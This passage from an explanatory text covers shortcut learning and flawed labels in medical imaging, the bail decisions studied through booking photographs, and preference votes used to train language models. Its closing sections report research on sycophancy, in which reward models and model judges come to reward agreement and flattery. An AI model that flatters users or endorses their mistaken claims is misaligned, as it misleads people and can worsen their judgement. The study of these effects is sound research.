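without any information about the lungs. In the mixed dataset, front-to-back images were rarer in the positive collection than in the negative one, so the same rule would score about 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A network that learned it from the Spanish images would therefore do badly on the mixed ones.

Some shortcuts may work at outside hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a network that recognized men would pass a test at a new hospital. They infer from the drop in AUC and these possible shortcuts that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, but they did not measure this directly.

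The researchers' explanation of how the data produced the shortcuts is well supported, because the descriptions of the collections list the images' sources. But they suspected that the separate sources were the problem before they made any heat maps. The maps helped them identify which traces of those sources the networks used. The fault lay in how developers had combined the images, so every diagnosis in the data could have been correct.

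*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) describes a similar fault in networks trained on 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients and 1,069 X-rays of patients with other kinds of pneumonia. The networks used areas outside the lungs to classify most of the images. All the images of other pneumonia predated the pandemic, so any change in equipment or routine since then could have helped the networks predict the label.

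### Testing a suspected shortcut in the data

Later researchers tested for suspected shortcuts without explaining a disease model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses "detectives", models that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness. If a detective separates a collection's positive images from its negative ones, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the shortcut is present. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

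One of those three was BIMCV, which also supplied the Spanish positive images. This does not contradict DeGrave and colleagues, who combined those images with negatives from elsewhere and found problems with markers and position. A detective can only find the kinds of shortcut its makers thought of.

Averaging the images is an even easier check. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images in each of their four collections, the averages showed the differences in markers and borders. Like the zeros in the pneumonia file's heart rates, these differences could be seen in the raw data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends checks of this kind before training, and lists shortcuts among the main reasons no clinically viable models had emerged a year into the pandemic. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are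 not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise every hospital that contributes to a dataset to supply both positive and negative images. Hospital-wide habits would then no longer predict the label, although differences in how a hospital X-rays its sickest patients still could.

### Pain in place of a radiologist's grade

The COVID-19 researchers began with a suspicion about their data, while researchers studying American knee patients changed the label to test whether the usual one was missing something.

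Osteoarthritis gradually damages the knee joint. Radiologists grade its severity from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report considerably more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Stress, isolation or other causes outside the knee might explain this, but the grades might also leave out damage inside the knee. The two explanations call for different treatment, since surgery can help only with damage inside the knee.

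The knee researchers had X-rays of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network to predict each patient's own pain score, from a questionnaire about activities such as straightening the knee. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean worse pain. After developing the network on 2,877 patients, they tested it on the other 1,295 by fitting

pain score = a + b × Black + c × severity,

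where "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of b is the racial gap that remains among patients with equal severity. Without the severity term, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse. The gap was 9.7 points when the radiologists' grade measured severity and 6.1 when the network's prediction did. The share explained is one minus the remaining gap divided by the original gap.

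| Gap in pain between | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Patients with lower and higher incomes | 16% | 32% |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

The 95% intervals for the share of the racial gap in pain that each measure accounted for were 3–16% for the grade and 33–56% for the network. The network's only input was the X-ray, so the image must contain information related to pain that the grade leaves out. Neither measure predicted an individual's pain well. The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain scores, and the grades for 10%.

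Part of the 43% could have come from the network recognizing patients' race. If a network could do that from a knee X-ray and predicted only each group's average pain, adjusting for its predictions would remove the whole racial gap without revealing damage in anyone's knee. This network had learned more than group membership, because the researchers found that its predictions were still related to pain among patients of the same race, income and education.

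In another experiment, which answers the objection better, they retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned directly that Black patients report more pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients explained, on average, 4.9 times as much as the grades. The researchers think diverse data helped the network learn features that matter more in underserved patients. Recognizing race could also account for some of the improvement.

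The researchers made heat maps by covering 1,024 regions, one at a time, with a smooth patch of average brightness and measuring how much the predicted pain changed. The most influential regions were in and around the joint space, where radiologists already look. This is some evidence that the network did not rely on a hospital's text marker, but it does not show what the radiologists had missed.

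The researchers say they could not determine which features the network used. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded accounted for 73% of the variation in its predictions, but adjusting for all of them did not weaken the relationship between the predictions and pain. In the 22% of observations that included an MRI scan, standard MRI scores explained 2% of the racial gap, while the network's predictions explained 52%.

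As with health costs, a second measure showed that the first had missed something, but it is less certain why. The scale was developed in white British populations, which may plausibly explain the gap, but nobody has tested this directly. Radiologists could start by comparing knees that have the same low grade but very different predictions, looking for a feature that the scale omits.

The grades also matter for treatment. If surgeons considered only knees with severe pain and a high grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify, compared with 22% if the network's prediction replaced the grade. The study could not show whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

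Pain scores are also a flawed target, because they record pain under whatever treatment people already receive. Black patients in the study had about twice the odds of taking opioids. If the opioids relieved some of their pain, their scores understate the pain they would have without the drugs.

### Planted faults that users did not know about

The COVID-19 researchers knew enough about their images to suspect the markers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what explanations offer someone with no such suspicion. They planted signals in hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, in knee X-rays and in photographs of dogs. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and they added it to the training images of one class only. To confirm that a network relied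 on it, they calculated

P(network predicts that class once the signal is added | it predicted another class before).

They called a network faulty if this probability was above 0.85 for at least one signal, and sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class. Then they compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The ranges below cover four ways of computing heat maps for the hand X-rays.

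| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of an image with the signal, against an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty and sound networks' maps of images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps located the tag well when the image contained one, but they did poorly with the blur. Someone who does not know about the tag may only look at images without it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps of such images would not reveal the fault. Their figures support this less clearly, because the maps of untagged images did differ between the faulty and sound networks. For three of the four methods, these maps had similarity scores below 0.4, which the researchers class as weak. But a user normally has no second network for comparison,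 and two sound networks might also produce different maps.

The maps also gave false alarms. When a network that did not rely on the tag processed a tagged hand X-ray, its map still resembled the ideal map of the tag, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted marker is therefore only a reason to suspect that a network uses it, so the marker swaps in the COVID-19 study are stronger evidence than its heat maps.

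Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. For the first, a concept score, the user collects example images of something, such as hospital tags, and a program calculates how sensitive the network's score for a class is to it. Concept scores exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. They did not expose the blur, and scores for ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, did not indicate that a network was faulty. The second kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. It can reveal a tag if the user happens to choose a tagged image and notices that the listed images also have tags.

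The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge networks that identified dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
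|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty networks. People who saw heat maps or concept scores rated them one point lower than the sound networks, so the explanations may have raised some doubt. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave the faulty networks a median rating below the middle of the scale. Even that result is only about noticing a fault, since nobody had to work out how the tags had got into the data.

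*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious signals. Both papers could be right, because an explanation can contain information about a fault without people noticing it.

Planted faults are probably easier to find in models with named inputs, like the stroke models that GPT-6 Astra audited, because an auditor can change one input at a time. With an image network, the auditor first has to decide what to change, which is difficult if the signal is a faint blur.

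### Clinicians who saw biased predictions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news outlet, each participant saw nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two descriptions had no model prediction, to measure baseline accuracy. Three had predictions from a standard model, and three had predictions from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations.

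Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with the standard model and its explanations, and 11.3 points below it with the biased model's predictions. Explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, even though they pointed to irrelevant features. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which is unrelated to why someone is struggling to breathe.

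Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would resist a bad prediction. They asked for a diagnosis, not for what was wrong with the model or its data. The bias would also have been hard to find from three patients, since an odd highlight in one image may be an accident. Janizek makes a related point about the COVID-19 detectors, which could seem to work well on a handful of X-rays even though problems became clear over many. An auditor with hundreds of maps and time to compare them might have noticed the emphasis on bones that the clinicians either missed or did not act on.

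A systematic review from May 2026, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons worked through the three conditions in the same order, so practice may have contributed to the gains. The experiment measured diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about whether heat maps help people investigate a dataset.

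The review also covers an experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts. Participants who saw images altered to change the model's prediction reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction than those who saw two kinds of highlighting. DeGrave and colleagues' redrawn X-rays, which were images of this kind, helped expose shortcuts, but the people who used them already suspected the data and tested what they saw. Greater trust could make an ordinary user less likely to question a faulty model.

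## Judges' detention decisions and defendants' faces

Researchers can also use altered images to study the people whose decisions became the labels. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), the economists Ludwig and Mullainathan did this with American pretrial hearings. A day or two after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, often for two to four months. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to find influences on these decisions that nobody had thought of.

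In a study of judges, the judge's decision is nearly the target variable itself, so a network that learns the judges' habits has learned something useful. The same decision would be a poor label for a tool meant to identify dangerous defendants.

The data came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte. They covered 51,751 arrests between 2017 and 2020, with each defendant's charge, prior record, booking photograph and pretrial outcome. About 23% of the defendants stayed in jail.

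### How well the photograph predicts the decision

Ludwig and Mullainathan trained one model on the written records and a neural network on the photographs alone, then combined the two predictions. The combination had an AUC of 0.780 and the photograph alone had 0.625. Since guessing scores 0.5, they credit the photograph with

(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) ≈ 45%

of the predictable part of the decisions. Measured by the share of variation explained, the figure is 27%, because the photograph explained 3% of the variation in decisions and everything together explained 11%. Most of what judges decided was unpredictable from either source.

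Neither percentage measures what the photograph adds to the records, because a photograph also reveals a defendant's gender and approximate age, which the records already contain. The network's predictions were about 12 percentage points higher for men than for women. A more informative comparison starts with demographics, skin tone and other people's ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy each defendant looked. These explained 1.6% of the variation in decisions, and adding the network's prediction raised this to 3.7%. The comparison did not adjust for charges or prior record.

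Defendants whose photographs put them in the top quarter of predicted detention were 20.4 percentage points more likely to be in jail than those in the bottom quarter. The gap between defendants with violent and non-violent charges was 4.8 points. Comparing these gaps overstates the photograph's importance, because the first is between the extremes of a score built to predict detention, while the second comes from one broad division of charges.

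When Ludwig and Mullainathan showed paid volunteers pairs of real photographs, matched by gender, race and age, the volunteers picked the jailed defendant 51.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The network had evidently learned something that the volunteers had not noticed.

### Generating pairs of faces

The researchers generated pairs of faces to identify it, because a heat map would not have done so. When they made a heat map for a network that estimates age, the map highlighted almost the whole face but did not show how the face would have to change to look older.

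To do this, they trained two more networks against each other. A generator, G, turned a list of 512 numbers, z, into a picture of a face, while a second network tried to tell these pictures from real booking photographs. Once the generated faces looked realistic, a program started from a random z and repeatedly applied

z ← z + α ∇m(G(z)),

where m is the predicted chance of detention and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇m(G(z)), is the direction in which changing z raises the prediction fastest. Subtracting the step lowers the prediction. Changing z instead of the pixels keeps the result looking like a face. In one pair, the two versions had predicted chances of 13% and 41%.

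Real photographs would be much harder to compare. If faces had 40 yes-or-no features and only one affected detention, two random faces would differ in about 20 of them. Someone comparing a jailed defendant with a released one could easily pick an irrelevant difference.

The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. Viewers picked the older face 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. Then 54 people looked at pairs of faces that differed in predicted detention and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy was little better than chance at first but reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed, nearly 40% described how well-groomed the person looked.

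For the second round, Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a new network on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, so that neither could help it predict detention. Another 52 people saw pairs based on this network, and about 22% of their comments described a wide, round or full face. The researchers call this feature "heavy-faced". A separate group of 343 people rated real booking photographs for both features on nine-point scales.

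| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted detention, per standard deviation of the rating | −1.7 points | −2.2 points |
| Actual detention, per standard deviation of the rating | −2.0 points | −2.8 points |
| Actual detention, top quarter of ratings against bottom quarter | −5.5 points | −7 points |

Judges released defendants with either feature more often. Together the two ratings explained only 0.6% of the variation in decisions. The two ratings and all the previously known features together explained only 27% of the variation in the network's predictions, so most of what the network had learned had still not been identified.

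A GAM trained on the court records could have shown a curve for age or prior convictions, but not for grooming, because the records had no column for it. People who compared the generated pairs of faces suggested a new column, which others could fill in by rating photographs. Radiologists could look for the unidentified signs of pain in the knee X-rays the same way, by comparing generated pairs that differed in predicted pain.

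The method can find only features that the generator can draw and people can describe. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, the working paper that preceded the article, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023) report that about 57% of the men's photographs used for training had a close match among the generated faces. A feature that occurred mainly in the unmatched photographs might never appear in a pair.

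### Guarding against stories told afterwards

Anyone who stares at two similar faces for long enough can find a difference and a reason why it matters. Ludwig and Mullainathan compare this to a Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. They therefore had outsiders describe the differences. Three research assistants who did not know the findings sorted the descriptions into categories, and a description counted only if at least two assistants put it in the same category.

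As a further check, different people rated grooming in the real photographs. If the viewers had imagined the difference in grooming, these ratings would probably have been unrelated to the network's predictions. Individual raters agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.14, so the main results use an average of about eleven ratings per photograph. Any remaining noise would tend to weaken the link between the ratings and detention.

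The researchers trained the network on 22,696 arrests and calculated their main results on another 9,604. They tried many models on those 9,604 cases while writing the article, so some results could have looked good by luck. But the main findings held up in another 19,009 arrests, which the researchers had set aside and left untouched until the journal accepted the article. All the arrests came from one county, so a local practice that linked appearance to detention would also appear in the set-aside data.

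When the new features were checked against known ones, the link between grooming and actual detention fell from 2.0 to about 1.0 percentage points per standard deviation and became only marginally significant. The link for heavy-facedness barely changed. The check adjusted for demographics, the ratings of competence and similar traits, volunteers' guesses and, for grooming, heavy-facedness. This adjustment may have gone too far, since people may look competent partly because they are well-groomed.

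In the working paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan also report separate results for men and women. After a similar adjustment, each extra point on the grooming scale was associated with a detention rate 2.5 percentage points lower among 2,092 women and 0.7 points lower among 7,511 men. The difference among men, who made up most of the defendants, could easily be chance, so the evidence that grooming matters for them is weak. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that it matters more for women.

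The researchers also tested whether experts already knew about these features. They asked 15 staff members at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on. Nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance other than race. After looking at real photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. The staff answered the first question before seeing any photographs, so the findings could not have influenced their answers. In the pneumonia project, by contrast, the doctors explained the asthma rule after hearing it.

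In 360 forecasts, the staff members' guesses and the network's predictions each explained about 1.7% of the variation in detention. Together they explained 3.4%, so they seem to contain mostly different information. But the sample was small and included no judges or prosecutors, and people may react to a feature without being able to name it.

### Whether the face influenced the judge

These checks support the claim that grooming and heavy-facedness predict detention. They do not establish that judges reacted to either.

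One reason for doubt is that, in the working paper, Ludwig and Mullainathan counted defendants as released only if they left jail within three days of arrest. Defendants who could not pay their bail in time therefore counted as detained. The data also combined the decisions of judges with those of magistrates, who hold the first hearing in Mecklenburg County.

Suppose a judge ignores appearance and sets bail at $2,000 for 100 tidy defendants and 100 untidy ones. If 85 of the tidy defendants can pay within three days but only 75 of the untidy ones can, the recorded detention rates will be 15% and 25%. A network would learn that untidy people are more likely to be detained, and a reader might conclude that the judge was prejudiced. Some judges set bail they know a defendant cannot pay, so failure to pay sometimes reflects the judge's intention. An analyst could check by predicting the bail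 amount instead of whether a defendant is detained. If only the ability to pay differed, appearance would not predict the amount.

The photograph may also indicate illness or drug use, either of which can leave someone thin-faced or unkempt. Ludwig and Mullainathan tried to rule this out by adjusting for drug charges and for volunteers' ratings of how mentally ill or poor each defendant looked, and both features still predicted detention. But a drug charge is a crude sign of drug use, and the ratings, which were based on photographs, miss any poverty or illness that doesn't show. Raters may also have judged people poor because they looked untidy. Medical and income records would be a better test.

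The circumstances of the arrest could matter too. Someone arrested after a fight or a night on the street will probably look dishevelled, and the judge may hear about those circumstances from the police. The network never received the police's written account. According to the working paper, some defendants appeared to be wearing jail jumpsuits in their photographs. The researchers had removed arrests recorded during a jail term, but the network may still have used clothing in some cases, much as the COVID-19 detectors used text markers.

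To test the effect of appearance directly, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,000 online participants. Each saw pairs of invented defendants with a charge, a prior record and a generated face, and chose which one to detain. A program had randomly varied how well-groomed or heavy-faced the defendants looked. Participants were slightly more likely to detain the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. One sentence in the working paper's appendix reports the opposite, probably by mistake, since the paper's introduction agrees with the published article.

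The effects were 1.3 percentage points for grooming, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance, and 1.9 points for heavy-facedness. Both are small, given that the faces in a pair differed by about four standard deviations in the feature. Participants were 31 points more likely to detain defendants whose charge and record put them in the riskiest tenth than those in the safest tenth. The experiment shows that appearance can influence such choices even when defendants have no chance to speak or act confidently, but it provides little evidence of how strongly appearance influences real judges, who have training and hear from lawyers.

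A field experiment could come closer. A jail could offer a random half of defendants a shave and clean clothes before their hearings. Their wealth, health and reason for arrest would stay the same, so a higher release rate would have to come from the change in appearance or from any confidence it gave them. Heavy-facedness is harder to change. Ludwig and Mullainathan mention altering the video in remote hearings, though they expect this to be legally doubtful. They also suggest varying the size of the judge's screen. If judges react to faces, appearance should predict detention less well on smaller screens.

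Differences between judges could provide another test, as differences between physicians did at Hospital D. *Distortion of Justice* (Stevenson, 2016) used differences between eight bail magistrates in Philadelphia to estimate how pretrial detention affects the outcome of a case. An analyst could use the same idea to study the causes of detention. If chance decides which judge a defendant sees, a strong link between grooming and detention under some judges and none under others would suggest that the judges' own behaviour matters. This pattern could also arise without any reaction to faces if some judges set higher bail than others, so the test should also use what the court ordered.

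### Whether the decisions were wrong

If judges react to faces, they could be using them as a clue to the risk of another arrest. Ludwig and Mullainathan test this by comparing how strongly detention correlates with the defendant's photograph and with that risk, as estimated from the records.

When the photograph-based prediction rises by 10 percentage points, the actual detention rate rises by 7.0 points. When the estimated risk of rearrest rises by 10 points, the detention rate rises by 6.1 points. If judges used the face only as a clue to risk, a 10-point rise in the photograph-based prediction would have to go with a rise in rearrest risk of

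10 × 0.6963 / 0.6103 ≈ 11.4 points.

Among released defendants, it was associated with a rise of only 6.1 points. Nobody knows how many detained defendants would have been arrested again if released. For the average across all defendants to reach 11.4, the rise among detained defendants would have to be 28.8 points, nearly five times the rise among released defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan find this implausible and tentatively conclude that judges are making errors.

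The calculation assumes that judges respond equally strongly to risk whether they infer it from a face or from a criminal record. It also relies on rearrests, which depend on whom the police choose to arrest. The researchers had no usable data on missed court dates, although flight risk is one of the two things the law tells judges to consider. They think this omission is unlikely to matter for facial features, but it could matter for grooming, because a homeless defendant may both look unkempt and have trouble getting to court.

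Predicting court outcomes from faces may remind readers of phrenology, the discredited belief that the shape of the head reveals character. Ludwig and Mullainathan respond that their network predicts what judges do, not what defendants do. *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) made the stronger claim that faces can be used to infer criminality. Wu and Zhang trained four models to distinguish convicted criminals from other people, using photographs of 1,856 people, and described the approach as free of human observers' biases.

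But convictions depend on human decisions too. Time in jail before trial affects a defendant's chance of pleading guilty, so if appearance influences detention, it could also influence who is convicted. A model trained on convictions might then learn which faces courts treat harshly, and its developers could mistake that pattern for a sign of criminality.

The generated pairs of faces cannot show how judges should have decided. Suppose two defendants have the same charge, record and risk, and a judge jails the untidy one and releases the tidy one because of how they look. The judge has treated them inconsistently, but the label does not show whether the judge should have released both or jailed both. That depends on how much risk the law allows a court to accept, and on what each defendant would have done if released.

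## Preference votes used to train language models

Companies that build language models also train them on people's decisions, though much smaller ones than a judge's. Someone reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. A reward model then learns to predict these votes by giving each answer a score r, so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores one point higher than B, the reward model gives A a 73% chance of winning. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, which can amplify a slight preference. For example, if answers with bullet points win 55% of votes against otherwise similar answers, their scores will be about 0.2 higher, and continued training towards higher scores may lead the language model to use bullet points almost every time.

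Each label is an annotator's quick vote between two answers. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the median comparison took 1.92 minutes. But developers usually want to know which answer the annotator would endorse after taking the time to check both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer contains a confident mistake and the other is correct but cautious. The mistaken answer is chosen by 65% of the voters who check nothing, who make up 80% of the total, and by 5% of the 20% who check. It then wins 53% of the votes, although only 5% of people would choose it after checking. Every vote is recorded correctly, so collecting more votes from the same people would not correct the result. In Tal's terms this is target specification bias, because the votes and the target are both preferences, but the target is what people would prefer after checking and most of them vote without checking.

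If a developer wants medically safe answers, preference votes are a proxy, because an answer can be preferred without being safe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, among answers to clinical cases, those with higher preference scores tended to do worse on the criteria most critical to safety.

Quick votes can still be good labels. Annotators in *JudgmentBench* spent a median of 4.73 minutes scoring answers against an expert-written rubric, but their faster comparisons were better at identifying the answers the researchers had designed to be better.

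### Do voters reward agreement?

Language models sometimes tell users what they want to hear, a habit that researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in the votes. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' votes that the AI company Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 named features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive. For each feature, φ was +1, 0 or −1, and the researchers fitted

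P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability and each α is a weight that anyone can read. This model predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, against about 72% for a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so very little accuracy was lost by making it readable.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

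In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers without internet access a helpful correction next to a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Since they were judging answers to somebody else's mistaken belief, flattery can't explain their errors. More likely, they couldn't tell which answer was right. Giving a random half of them a search engine would have measured how much being able to check the answers mattered.

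The assistants in that paper, such as Claude 2 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but its explanation of sycophancy has lasted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation again and, unlike the earlier weights, distinguished agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

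The comparisons come from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people vote on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries each choose among four answers. The table gives, in percentage points, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user minus the share in which it agreed less.

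| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Voters' overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with valid claims. But Chatbot Arena users strongly favoured answers that agreed with invalid moral and interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute the contrast with Community Alignment partly to the different tasks given to voters. Chatbot Arena users may just pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment annotators know the project is about values.

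Fair votes could also produce a sycophantic reward model. If most users are right, answers that agree with them usually deserve to win, and a reward model that can't judge the claims will learn to reward agreement itself. It uses agreement as a proxy for correctness, just as gender was a proxy for the missing skill in the admissions example. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for truthfulness, but they relied on GPT-4 to judge it.

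An assistant's sycophancy may come from the votes of language models rather than people, because developers also use models as judges. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) that such judges preferred the more flattering of two otherwise similar answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. People may be more susceptible to flattery when the conversation is about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, even though those answers had worsened their judgement.

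### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

Sharma and colleagues could find preferences only among the 23 features they had thought of. A sparse autoencoder can suggest features that nobody listed. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used one to look for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline.

The starting point is a text embedding, e, which in their work is a list of 1,536 numbers. As with the master's applications, the individual numbers have no readable meaning. The autoencoder re-expresses them in two steps:

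z = TopK(W(e − b) + c), ê = Vz + d.

The first step calculates a value for each of M features and sets all but the K largest to zero. The second approximates the embedding from those K values. Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constants b, c and d to make the error ‖e − ê‖² small. The limit on active features makes them readable. Someone who had to describe every meal with four words from a fixed list of 32 would want each word to stand for a common ingredient, and training similarly tends to make each feature stand for a pattern common in the embeddings.

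Next, a regression selects the features that best predict the outcome, with a penalty on the number of features it uses. A language model compares texts in which a selected feature is strong with texts in which it is weak, and proposes a name for the difference. Another language model then labels new texts using only that name. If those labels still predict the outcome, the name has passed a test on data not used to choose it.

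This final test matters because a name never fits a feature exactly. Write S(Z) for the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without feature Z, and S(Ẑ) for the same difference when the name decides which texts count. Movva and colleagues prove that, for outcomes between 0 and 1,

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(Ẑ = 0), P(Z = 0)).

Precision and recall measure how often the name and the feature occur together. If both are 80%, δ is at least 0.2. All but one of the significant differences in headlines were 0.16 or smaller, so a name that fits this well could in principle have no relation to clicks. The inequality explains why good names are useful, but only the held-out test shows that a particular name predicts anything.

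On headlines, restaurant reviews and US Congress speeches, 45 of 60 proposed names passed, compared with at most 24 for each of three rival methods. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock drew more clicks, and those with a question for the reader drew fewer. The website had shown each reader one of two headlines at random, so something in the wording caused the difference in clicks. It remains uncertain whether the cause was the named feature or something that tends to accompany it.

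### The features that won votes

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to preference votes. They subtracted the embedding of answer B from that of answer A and trained an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder had 32 features, of which an average of four were active per pair. A feature's value is positive if A has more of it and negative if B has more.

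The autoencoder never receives the votes, so its features describe only how the two answers differ. This already reveals something about a dataset. Voters can't express a preference about religion, for instance, if both answers always treat it alike. The votes come in afterwards, through

P(A beats B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is one feature and ℓ is the difference in word count, so that β does not merely reflect a preference for longer answers.

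GPT-5 proposed a name for each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature was strong. A smaller model then used each name to label 300 held-out pairs, and the researchers kept the names whose labels correlated significantly with the feature. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features in a dataset passed this test. The average correlation was only 0.33, so a name is a rough guide, and Movva and colleagues advise users to read examples with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions.

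They applied the method to seven datasets. On the five they discuss most, the features predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model. By their calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, even though Sharma and colleagues' 23 features had nearly matched a large reward model on HH-RLHF. The two studies used different measures and selections of data, but another plausible reason for the contrast is that GPT-4 could judge whether an answer was truthful or suited the prompt, and the difference between two embeddings mostly doesn't show this.

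| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
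| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

PRISM contains votes on conversations about values and contested topics. The Reddit labels come from upvotes on people's comments. Jokes made an answer more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes these datasets trains the reward model on conflicting preferences about jokes.

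Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they chose an answer. At least one of the four active features matched the written reason in 60% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. This is decent evidence that the features relate to what people noticed, but it doesn't test for influences that people don't notice or don't mention.

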